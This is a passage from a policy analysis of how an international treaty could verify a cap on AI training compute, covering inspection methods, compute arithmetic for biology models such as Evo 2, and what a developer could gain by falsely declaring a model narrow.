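Once the treaty has a counting rule, inspectors need evidence of what a developer ran. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, says inspectors have to check both that declared work is genuine and follows the rules, and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. A cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to defeat, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check.

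The MIRI draft starts by requiring governments to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility within 120 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. For a university genetics laboratory with 64 chips, this could be a bigger change than the cap itself.

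Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and electricity demand, and that intelligence services can probably find those with about 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Knowing the number of chips lets inspectors put a ceiling on the compute:

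compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 FP8 operations per second, twice its FP16 speed. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, which adds up to 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. The draft can leave such small clusters unmonitored because a group with 16 chips can train small models freely but would need a very long run to break the cap.

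By the same arithmetic, a thousand H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days and 100 reach it in about four months, so enforcing a cap at that level depends heavily on finding medium-sized clusters. Scher and colleagues doubt that clusters of either size would be easy to find. Reaching Aguirre's cap with 100 chips would take about 320 years. A low cap prohibits more of the dangerous training but is much harder to enforce, whether or not narrow systems get a higher limit.

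Utilisation is the least certain number in the formula. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the skill of the programmers. Over 30 days, 1,000 H100s could therefore perform between about 5 × 10^22 and 4.6 × 10^24 FP8 operations. An inspector who knows only the number of chips and how long they ran cannot tell whether the owner stayed well below the cap or used more than four times the compute it allows.

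Inspectors could assume that all the work was done efficiently and ask the owner to account for the chips' time. Suppose the genetics laboratory declares 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP in 16-bit numbers. At 50% utilisation that should take about 556,000 chip-hours. If the electricity meters show that the chips were active for 800,000 chip-hours, the unexplained 244,000 chip-hours would have been enough for another 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP of secret training.

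The laboratory might also have worked inefficiently. At 35% utilisation, the declared run would take nearly 794,000 chip-hours, which would account for almost all of the time used. Baker and colleagues recognise that assuming high efficiency can cause false alarms, and suggest that inspectors help developers use their chips more efficiently. Scientific groups would probably need that help more than large AI companies, which employ specialists to do this work.

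Measuring the electricity more closely would narrow the range, but converting electricity use into a number of operations is difficult. The number format, the cooling and the movement of data between memory and processor all affect how much energy an operation takes. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

The count also depends on which operations inspectors include. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. Baker and colleagues distinguish model FLOP, which count each operation once, from hardware FLOP, which include the repeats. Repeating the whole first pass through the model would raise the usual six operations per parameter per token to eight. The laboratory's 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP would become 1.3 × 10^24, above the cap, although the finished model would be the same. The MIRI draft counts "total operations"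 but doesn't specify whether repeats are included.

### Checking what the chips did

Inspectors next have to distinguish training from inference, which is the use of a finished model. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing AI systems, so most chips in a monitored data centre could be running permitted services. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does. Scher and colleagues would therefore let inspectors require slow connections, so that the chips can answer users' questions but not easily train a large model.

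This works well for a data centre that only runs chatbots. It is harder to apply to a scientific computing centre, where the same chips may run a climate simulation and then train a model on the results. Large simulations often need fast connections too. The draft lets officials restrict the number formats that chips can use, to keep AI separate from other work. For example, chips limited to 64-bit numbers would suit many simulations but be slow at training. The chemistry group would then need one set of chips for its simulations and another for its model.

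Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with work that isn't AI. Scientists could run it on other kinds of chips, or inspectors could examine the code and classify it. Scientists could also show inspectors any work that isn't confidential, which includes much climate research. Inspectors can also consider whether a claim is plausible. A leading AI company that said it had spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations would attract suspicion.

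The strongest check on declared training is to rerun part of it. Developers routinely save copies of a model as it trains, called checkpoints. An inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, trains from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result is close to the later one. Inspectors wouldn't have to repeat the whole run. If a developer had faked 5% of the segments between checkpoints, an inspector who reran 60 random segments out of 1,000 would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one fake. The method also works for many simulations, since they save their state from time to time.

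Rerunning work has weaknesses that random sampling cannot fix. A developer might construct records that pass the test without having done the declared work, and use the time for something else. Proposed defences include requiring the developer to start from verifiably random parameters and to present the data in a random order. Baker and colleagues call these defences powerful, but note that experimental tests have been limited and that somebody might invent a new attack. A random order also doesn't suit systems that generate their own data as they learn, including some scientific models, such as a version of the protein model that learns continuously from its own predictions.

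The rerun also lets inspectors count operations directly. They can calculate the number from the model's design, or use software to record each operation in a small segment and multiply up to the full run. Measurement would be particularly useful for scientific models that aren't standard transformers, because the rule of six operations per parameter per token can be badly wrong for them. For example, a model that passes its data through the same parameters several times performs more operations than the rule predicts.

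### What is feasible now

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three depend on people: protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The others use security features built into AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. States could soon start using the methods that depend on people. The technical methods could probably be circumvented until engineers make much more progress, and many of the necessary devices do not yet exist or have not been seriously tested.

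Methods that depend on people work best for very large projects. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and any of them could have reported a violation. But a small, loyal team could probably manage a million-dollar run at the Strict Threshold. Many scientific models also come from small teams, so a government hiding a general-purpose run inside a genomics programme would not need to trust many people.

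The technical methods have a similar problem with scale. Baker and colleagues write about projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and they say their verification options don't necessarily cover small models, which are typically narrow. Two thousand H100s running for 60 days at FP8 and 50% utilisation would perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24. Baker and colleagues' findings are therefore much better evidence that Aguirre's cap can be verified than that a cap at 10^24 can be.

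Measurement errors make the low cap even harder to check in a large data centre. Suppose sensors can account for 95% of the activity of 100,000 H100s over a month. The remaining 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FP8 operations in that time, or 13 times the cap. Sensors alone could not rule out training, so inspectors would also have to rely on slow connections and a physical presence.

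Scher and colleagues accept that the technology is immature and begin with on-site inspectors. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance about a facility, its owner has to switch the chips off until they can. This makes the draft enforceable with today's tools, but shutdowns would severely disrupt the work of anyone who shares the hardware, including scientists. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that better security features in the chips themselves would take two to five years to develop. Manufacturers would then need more time to produce new chips or modify old ones.

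Confidentiality is the other large obstacle. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) analyses several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, because governments may refuse any agreement they cannot verify. Its publisher, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says the ideal scheme would prove compliance while protecting each side's most important secrets. For the genetics laboratory, those secrets might include patients' DNA as well as the model.

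More recent work offers some hope. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing governments or companies to reveal their secrets. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines how each of the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods for inspecting nuclear facilities might apply to AI. Experience with cameras and seals would help inspectors guard chips. Counting operations is a newer problem, and progress depends on the sensors and tests that Baker and colleagues want engineers to develop.

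### The simplicity argument

A uniform cap lets inspectors check a number without agreeing on what a model is for. American and Chinese inspectors might disagree about whether a DNA model was narrow and still agree that the laboratory had trained it with 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The point Scher and colleagues make about numerical caps and disputed wording also counts against a higher limit for narrow systems, though they do not use it that way.

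A compute count is also harder to falsify by disguising the training data. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could obscure what a model is learning, for example by making biological sequences look like something else. This might fool an inspector judging the purpose of the run, but it would not reduce the number of operations needed to train the model, so the cap would still apply.

Counting compute also requires judgement, which weakens the argument. Inspectors would have to decide whether 20 trials are one run, whether repeated calculations count, and how to weight a 32-bit number, and governments could dispute each of these decisions. In Aguirre's rule, "significant" human input is as open to interpretation as "narrow".

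Negotiators can settle most of these disputes in advance. A technical annex could fix the weight for every number format and state when successive runs count as one. These rules would apply equally to a DNA model and a language model, so a developer would gain nothing by describing the model differently. Disputes about purpose can't be settled this way, because no annex could list every future model and say whether it was narrow. The advantage of settling disputes in advance favours a rule like the MIRI draft's, which ignores most of a model's history, over Aguirre's, which needs a new judgement about each source of data. However, the simpler rule does not account for abilities that a small model has inherited from a larger one.

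A uniform cap would also save inspectors less work than the argument implies. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft requires developers to submit all their code and give inspectors access to all their data. Inspectors must confirm that the code uses only approved techniques, and officials can pause a run if the model shows worrying capabilities. Baker and colleagues point out that much of the difficulty is the same for any rule, because inspectors have to establish which model, data and code a developer used before they can run the tests the rule requires. Inspectors who had confirmed the genetics laboratory's total would already have access to the DNA data they needed to judge whether its model was narrow. A higher limit for narrow models would add the work of making that judgement and the risk of getting it wrong.

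## How much compute narrow scientific models use

The genetics laboratory has a close real-life counterpart. Evo 2 is a DNA model that the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, built with Nvidia and several universities and released in February 2025. It learned to predict the next DNA letter from the genomes of bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms, and it can estimate whether a mutation is likely to cause disease. Training it took more than twice the compute that the MIRI draft allows.

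Most biology models are far smaller than Evo 2. How much a uniform cap would hinder science therefore depends on how many other models are close to the cap and how much they would improve by exceeding it.

### Evo 2 and the cap

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe a model with 40.3 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The usual estimate gives

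6 × (40.3 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

which matches the figure they publish. Nvidia puts the training data at 8.85 trillion letters from about 128,000 genomes, so the developers went through it slightly more than once. A single pass would still have taken about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

The estimate is rough because the rule of six operations was made for transformers, and Evo 2 combines a transformer's attention mechanism with convolutions, which take less compute. Brixi and colleagues also left out the effects of number formats and of how much DNA the model reads at once. That amount grew from about a thousand letters to a million during training, and attention takes more compute per letter on longer stretches, so the true count may well be higher. The estimate would have to be more than double the true figure for Evo 2 to fit under the cap.

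Inspectors would have had trouble accounting for all of the chips' working time. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, an article for general readers, reports that the model was trained on 2,000 H100s. According to *RAGenome* (2026), a paper on another DNA model, the training took several months. If that means three months, the chips could have performed about 1.5 × 10^25 16-bit operations at full speed, and the declared run would account for only 15% of them. An inspector who assumed 50% utilisation would find enough unexplained time for another 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five times the cap. Trial runs, breakdowns and inefficient code could explain all of it, but the developers would need records to prove that.

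Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the team could have kept the model's size and trained it on 4.1 trillion letters, or kept all the data and trained a model with about 18 billion parameters. A copy of the project's code page, *Evo 2*, advertises a later version with 20 billion parameters and "40B-level performance", which suggests that half the parameters were unnecessary. But if the developers made that version by shrinking the finished larger model, they could not have done so under the cap, because training the larger model exceeded it.

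The smaller Evo 2 7B, which would clearly have been legal, is better evidence. It has 6.5 billion parameters, despite its name, and its developers trained it on 2.4 trillion letters. That comes to about 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of the cap.

Brixi and colleagues tested both versions on mutations from ClinVar, a public archive of human mutations. This test is close to what the genetics laboratory wants to do. For single-letter changes in the parts of genes that encode proteins, the large version ranked fourth and the small one fifth, behind three models that were more specialised. For insertions and deletions in those regions, both beat every other model tested. The large version did better than the small one at some subtler tasks, such as predicting how quickly cells break down RNA. The team's most striking medical result, a classifier for mutations in the breast cancer gene BRCA1,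 also used the large version and scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The ClinVar evidence suggests that the laboratory could do much of its work with a model under the cap. It would lose some accuracy on harder problems, and nobody can predict which of those problems will matter to patients.

### Other models near the limits

*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by the research group Epoch AI, covers 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. Compute estimates exist for only a small share of them and range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. The largest training runs in biology used about a hundredth as much compute as those for leading general-purpose systems.

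Brixi and colleagues also list compute estimates for other large biology models. Two of these, ESM3 and xTrimoPGLM, are protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Evo 1 is the predecessor of Evo 2. For AlphaFold, Asimov Press says only that Evo 2 took about 150 times as much compute, without specifying which version of AlphaFold it means.

| Model | Subject | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure | Over 10^22 | Over 10^23 | Over 10^24 | Over 10^25 |
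|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 40B | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | Developers' published estimate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | Published by Brixi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xTrimo 100B | Proteins | 6.0 × 10^23 | Published by Brixi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Evo 2 7B | DNA | 9.4 × 10^22 | Calculated from parameters and tokens | Yes | No | No | No |
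| AlphaFold, version unspecified | Protein structures | About 1.5 × 10^22 | Calculated from the ratio in Asimov Press | Yes | No | No | No |
| Evo 1 | DNA | 1.26 × 10^22 | Developers' published estimate | Yes | No | No | No |
| Evo 2 1B | DNA | 6.6 × 10^21 | Calculated from parameters and tokens | No | No | No | No |

The figure for xTrimo agrees with Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, which puts it at six times the 10^23 threshold in the former US executive order. The figure for ESM3 is harder to reproduce. Training a model with its listed 98 billion parameters on one pass through 771 billion tokens would take only 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the published total. About 2.4 passes would account for the difference.

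If a model trains on the same data several times, a developer who declares only the size of the dataset could appear to be well under a treaty's compute cap when the run violates it. The declaration form should therefore ask how many tokens the model processed, including repeats.

These tallies cover only biology, so they don't show how close models of weather, materials or driving come to the cap. A drafter would need a similar count for each field before setting a limit.

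Within biology, specialised models such as AlphaFold fall further below a compute cap than protein language models do. In a separate analysis of 163 models with known compute, Epoch AI found that the top protein language models used about ten times as much as the top specialised ones. If ESM3 is representative of the top protein language models, the largest specialised models used about 10^23 FLOP.

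The Monitored Threshold of 10^22 would affect more biologists than the cap. Training Evo 1, AlphaFold and Evo 2 7B would have required approval and monitoring, even though each used less than a tenth of the compute the cap allows.

Most laboratories also can't afford a training run large enough to reach the cap. Epoch AI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs in the high millions of dollars, several times MIRI's estimate of around a million. Universities produce the vast majority of the biology models in Epoch AI's survey, but companies account for a much larger share of the 72 that it classes as notable. A cap at that level would mostly restrict companies and a few well-funded institutes, at least until computing gets cheaper.

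### Protein models stopped gaining from size on one major test

Proteins offer the best evidence on whether larger models are worth having, because biologists have a shared test. In a deep mutational scan, they make thousands of altered versions of a protein and measure how well each still works, called its fitness. ProteinGym, a public benchmark, collects 217 of these experiments. Researchers use a protein language model to calculate how probable each altered sequence is, rank the sequences by probability, and compare that ranking with the ranking by measured fitness. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

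In tests of *RITA* (2022), a family of protein language models, predictions across 94 experiments improved as the models grew. Later models did not keep improving with size. The blogger arogozhnikov (2026), summarising a post by ProteinGym co-creator Pascal Notin, writes that in several families of models, accuracy levels off above a billion parameters and declines above five billion. The leading methods combine a protein's three-dimensional structure with alignments, which line up related proteins from different species. Even very simple methods of this kind beat models with billions of parameters.

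A model that stops improving with size at five billion parameters gains little from a cap above 10^24 FLOP. It could process 33 trillion tokens before reaching that limit, more than 40 times the data listed for ESM3.

In *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated why larger protein language models can be worse at predicting fitness. These models estimate how likely a sequence is to occur, which biologists use as a stand-in for how well the protein works. Hou and colleagues found that model size, the choice of training data and random variation in training can all pull the estimate away from real fitness. This could happen, for example, because databases contain more sequences from closely studied organisms. A bigger model may learn that imbalance more exactly without learning more about what makes a protein work. The preprint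 *Protein Language Models* similarly suggests that larger models help only if the databases represent fitness accurately.

Other researchers see signs that protein language models use more compute than they need. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined the ESM2 family layer by layer and found that models with 650 million parameters or more reached strong ProteinGym scores by their middle layers and gained little from the rest. In *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024), Serrano, Ciudad and Molina found diminishing returns from model size and a plateau in training error. Valence Labs' *Tackling protein language model training* describes a model that a Genentech group trained in 24 GPU-hours. The model predicted fitness about as well as one that took more than 15,000 times as long to train.

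*ProtLingo* (2026), a paper on a more efficient design, offers some contrary evidence. It tested several models under the same conditions, and the larger ones generally scored highest. However, the baselines it names have 150 and 650 million parameters, so the comparison may not include models large enough for accuracy to start falling.

Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, tested whether more training data would make these models more accurate. They trained 14 models of the same design, each on a different yearly snapshot of a public protein database from 2011 to 2024, and tested them on 213 ProteinGym datasets. Accuracy rose in some years and fell in others, and it dropped between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained another billion sequences. The average correlation in the best year was only 0.38.

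Laboratory measurements helped much more. When Spinner and colleagues gave a simple statistical model the results for 10% of the mutations in each experiment, the correlation rose to 0.52, and with 80% it reached about 0.675. These figures are probably too high, because the same position in a protein could appear in both the training and the test data. But a comparison across separate experiments on one bacterial enzyme gave a similar result, with measurements from a single earlier experiment producing a correlation of about 0.6. Models without laboratory data reached roughly that level only after a decade of new sequences.

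Spinner and colleagues think the models have not yet been trained on enough useful data, and they want biologists to choose more carefully what they collect. Whether they are right or the field has already run out of useful data, a laboratory that wants to predict the effects of mutations would do better to spend its money on experiments than on a training run above the cap.

### DNA models gain unevenly, and weather models gain more steadily

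Larger DNA models tend to perform better, but by less than a language-model developer would expect. In *GENEB*, Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) compared 40 DNA models on 100 tasks, such as finding the stretches of DNA that switch genes on. They left each model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output, so that differences in scores came from the models. Scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

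Larger models tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.573 between size and average score. But models with more than a billion parameters beat those with fewer than 200 million by only 0.075 points, and in 25 comparisons a model beat one at least five times its size. One model with 86 million parameters beat another with 537 million by 0.11 points. Size made no statistically significant difference in identifying the species or finding where DNA is accessible. A model's design and how well its training data matched the task often mattered more than its size.

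*C3P* (2026), a study of how bacteria control their genes, tested models on finding genes that *E. coli* switches on and off together. PromoGen2, with 149 million parameters, scored about the same as Evo 2 7B, which has over 40 times as many. PromoGen2 works on sequences of up to 256 letters, far shorter than those Evo 2 can handle.

How well Evo 2 performs depends on which models it is compared with. Arogozhnikov reports that it is near the bottom of the ProteinGym ranking, which includes methods that use protein structures and sequence alignments. Brixi and colleagues call it competitive with leading protein language models, but they compared it only with models that also predict a sequence one unit at a time. The developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data to prevent anyone from using the model to design dangerous ones. ProteinGym contains viral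 proteins, so this precaution may have lowered Evo 2's score.

Scale may also have given Evo 2 an ability its developers did not set out to create. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, describes work by Breslow and colleagues on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the input without further training. Scientists knew this ability from language models and had assumed that it came from properties of human language. Evo 2 had it too, and outperformed language models of similar size. Aguirre's test of narrowness relies on the assumption that a narrow model stays predictable at any size, and this finding weakens that assumption, even though Evo 2 still reads and writes only DNA and so isn't a general-purpose system.

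Weather models scale with compute more like language models do. Subramanian, Nigmetov and Morozov (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, trained models of different sizes at several compute budgets to find the best size for each budget. The models followed predictable trends as model size, data and compute grew. When they extrapolated these trends to larger scales, they found possible limits to performance.

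*Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) examines how to divide a growing compute budget between training steps and parameters. In its tests, training for more steps worked better than adding parameters, partly because the models had not finished learning. Limited memory kept the models small, so the result might differ for larger ones.

Forecasters therefore have a better reason than protein scientists to want larger runs. For a treaty, what matters most is the run size at which performance levels off. If it is below 10^24 FLOP, the cap would not hold forecasters back. If it is far above, they would have a strong case for permission to exceed the cap.

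### Data as the limit

Epoch AI considers the availability and quality of data a bigger constraint on biological AI than compute. It draws no conclusion about treaties, but if it is right, a uniform cap would probably hinder biology less than the size of Evo 2 suggests, because most laboratories would run short of useful data before they reached the cap.

Most plant and animal DNA does not encode proteins, and much of it is repetitive. While developing Evo 2, Brixi and colleagues found that a model trained on long stretches of raw genomes did poorly on practical tasks. They instead concentrated on the regions in and around genes, and gave repetitive DNA a tenth of the normal weight. Operations used on repeats count toward a cap like any others, so a laboratory under a cap has a strong reason to clean its data.

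The shortage of varied data may not last. Spinner and colleagues cite an estimate that the Earth has up to a trillion species of microbes, most of them unsequenced. Cheaper sequencing could give biologists far more varied data, which might make a larger model worth training. The protein database that Spinner and colleagues studied is growing quickly, but mostly with sequences that resemble those it already contains.

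Other fields can generate their own data. A system that learns a game by playing against itself can always generate more matches, and a chemist can simulate as many molecules as the available computers allow. Compute is more likely to be the limit in these fields, so the evidence from proteins doesn't reliably show how much a cap would hold them back.

### What a cap of 10^24 would block

People could keep using Evo 2 under a cap on training, because the MIRI draft allows continued use of existing systems and the Arc Institute has released the model's parameters for anyone to download. The institute reports that by March 2026, users had sent more than six million requests to the 40-billion-parameter version through one popular website. Researchers had applied it to Alzheimer's disease and livestock breeding. One group distilled it into a smaller model for studying how DNA folds, cutting the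 time and memory needed by a factor of 500.

Scientists could also keep adapting Evo 2. The draft allows 10^23 FLOP of post-training on an older model, enough to train Evo 2 on another 410 billion DNA letters. Most adaptations need far less. To design viruses that kill bacteria, Arc Institute scientists trained Evo 2 further on thousands of genomes similar to that of ΦX174, a virus with about 5,400 DNA letters. They tested 285 designs, and 16 worked. Ten thousand such genomes would contain 54 million letters, and 100 passes through them would take about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the level at which the draft requires approval.

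Much of biology already relies on adapting existing models. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey, 253 were adapted from earlier ones, 58 of them from the ESM-2 protein models. A cap on new training runs would still allow these projects, but the base models they depend on would slowly go out of date.

The cap would block successors to the largest current models, which are Evo 2 and the biggest protein language models. A larger successor to Evo 2 would need permission. ESM3 exceeds the limit by only 7%, so its developers could have complied by making the model slightly smaller or training it slightly less.

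Growth in training compute could bring models in other fields up to the cap. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of leading protein and DNA language models has grown 3.7-fold a year since May 2021 (plausible range 2.0 to 6.0). For specialised protein models, it estimates 2.2-fold a year since May 2022 (range 1.1 to 7.4). At 2.2-fold, a model at 10^23 FLOP would reach the cap in about three years. At 1.1-fold it would take 24 years, and at 7.4-fold just over one, so the trend is almost useless for predicting when structure predictors would need relief.

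Growth seems to have slowed. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, report that biology models scaled rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed notably. If DNA models had kept growing 3.7-fold a year after Evo 2's release, the largest would have reached about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by October 2026. *RAGenome*, from that month, still names Evo 2 as the latest step up in scale. Companies may have trained larger models without publishing them, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it knows little about what drug companies build in-house.

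Lowering the cap would restrict scientific models sooner than growth in their compute use would. If the cap were cut threefold each year to match algorithmic progress, then after two years a new model trained with as much compute as xTrimo would be illegal, and one trained with as much as Evo 2 7B would barely fit under the cap.

The case for a higher limit is therefore stronger for later decades than for today. In biology, a uniform cap of 10^24 would now stop a handful of projects, and most of the published tests suggest that those projects would gain modestly from the extra compute. The tests are a less reliable guide to much larger models. Spinner and colleagues cite an analysis in which performance improved predictably with scale on only 39% of 46 tasks. A uniform cap without exceptions would prevent anyone from finding out whether a DNA model ten times the size of Evo 2 could do something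 that no smaller model can.

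## What a false claim of narrowness would gain

A uniform cap would block a handful of biology projects today. Whether that loss is justified depends on what a dishonest developer could do with the extra compute a higher limit would allow. None of the proposals includes that calculation, so most of the argument has to be inferred from research on how fast AI methods improve and from a dispute about whether rules should be based on compute at all.

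### The backstop argument

Suppose a company wants to train a language model with more compute than the general cap allows, and declares it as a genomic model. Under a uniform cap, the company can't use any more compute even if the inspectors believe the lie. If narrow systems have a limit k times the general cap, a company that fools the inspectors can use k times as much compute as its honest rivals.

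The drafter can choose how much more compute to allow systems declared narrow, but can't control the probability that a false declaration passes. That probability could rise years after ratification if somebody finds a better way to disguise a general system as a narrow one. Under a uniform cap, a false declaration gains no extra compute even if it passes.

With a general cap of 10^24 FLOP and k = 10, a developer whose false claim of narrowness was accepted could train with 10^25 FLOP. By the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's figures, that is about twice the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B, a language model OpenAI released for public download in 2025. It is also about half the usual estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of such a run at about $7 million in 2024, which would not deter a company or a government. A thousand H100s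 could finish the run in about four months.

A false declaration can still help a developer under a uniform cap if it loosens other rules. The institute expects inspectors to check monitored runs against a "Whitelist" of methods that existed before the agreement. Suppose a treaty kept one compute cap but let narrow systems use newer methods. If methods improve threefold a year, after three years a company that passed off its language model as narrow would gain as much as if it had 27 times the compute, which is more than the tenfold limit would have given it. A drafter who wants a backstop therefore has to apply the rules on methods uniformly too, at least for large runs.

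### What the extra compute buys in capability

Companies often keep training compute secret, so few models have both a reliable compute figure and comparable test scores. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese language model from September 2025, has both. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post by a MIRI researcher, the model's training took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is between the two limits. It scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, while GPT-4 scored 21.5 with about five times the compute. The index favors recent models because it includes tasks, such as using software tools, that hardly anybody trained models for in 2023, but the gap is very large.

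The researcher predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would reach a score of 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A critic who doubted the post's method forecast a similar 3 × 10^23. Both expected a model well under the 10^24 cap to match one that had needed almost four times the cap a year earlier. Both gave wide ranges, and the researcher's extended to 1.9 × 10^24, above the cap.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to estimate what the two limits would mean in late 2026. It combines 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. In its central estimate, better methods add about 0.3 points a year at fixed compute, and the slope it uses for compute implies that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 points.

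If those trends have continued since GPT-4, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in October 2026 would score about 2.16, and one trained with 10^25 FLOP about 2.54. The first score matches that of o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and the second is slightly above that of o3, from April 2025. Ho and colleagues also found that models with higher scores can complete longer tasks, measured by how long the tasks take a person. By their conversion, the smaller model could manage tasks of about half an hour and the larger one tasks of about two hours, so a successful lie would let the company's model handle tasks roughly four times as long.

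This extrapolation could be badly wrong. Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of compute from twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama family, and each generation gives a different estimate. Depending on which one is used, the 10^24 model could be anywhere from about the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, to that of GPT-5. Even the larger model would probably be well behind the best general-purpose systems of late 2026.

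A company that lied about narrowness to train with 10^25 FLOP, using the methods of 2025, would probably end up with a model much like those above 10^24 FLOP that anyone can already download. Defenders of a higher limit could use this against the backstop argument, although none of the proposals does so. The extra compute becomes more dangerous when a company can combine it with methods that developers lacked when they trained the downloadable models.

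### What it buys in time

Progress in methods gives everyone some of what the liar gets, only later. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, an honest developer who stays at the general cap can match the liar's model after t years, where g^t = k. Solving for t gives

t = ln k / ln g

With k = 10, everything depends on g, and published estimates of g differ enormously.

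Scher and colleagues take their threefold figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 by how well each predicted text it had not seen. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, which is slightly less than a threefold improvement a year. At a threefold rate, ten times the compute gives the same gain as 2.1 years of algorithmic progress. The paper's 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which would change that 2.1 years to between 1.4 and 3.9 years.

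That estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Much of the progress since 2023 has come from later stages, such as training models to reason before answering. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues uses benchmark scores, which reflect those stages. It finds that the compute needed falls sixfold each year, so ten times the compute is worth 1.3 years of progress. The range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall each year, mostly because results differ between the Llama generations.

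The post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates progress more directly. For each level of the Artificial Analysis index, the researcher measured how quickly the record for the smallest training run to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was sixteenfold a year. An average that gave more weight to the better-documented levels was 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60. At sixtyfold a year, a tenfold increase in compute is equivalent to less than seven months of algorithmic progress.

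Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models in 2025, whereas the MIRI researcher included them because existing models will normally help to train new ones. The researcher also measured catch-up, meaning how little compute developers need to repeat what somebody has already achieved. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because the pioneers have shown that the goal is possible and their models can supply training data.

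The method is also fragile, because one compute estimate that is too low can set a false record. The rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. The critic pointed out that later models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks and reasoning models do more of their computing after training. The researcher's own overall estimate was twentyfold, lower than the headline figure, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

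One comparison in the post closely resembles the choice between the two limits. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which the general cap would allow. It outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had released seven and a half months earlier and trained with roughly ten times as much compute. A developer that lied to get the higher limit would have held that particular advantage for less than a year. However, the smaller model writes much longer answers, so it costs more to run.

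Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay that reviews these and other estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Its author's best guess is that progress, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, a tenfold limit would equal one year of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, cites three sources that put progress at three to four times a year, so the lower estimates still have support.

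| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Value of ten times the compute | Value of twice the compute | A 10^24 cap after three years, if lowered to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 7.6 months | 3.7 × 10^22 |
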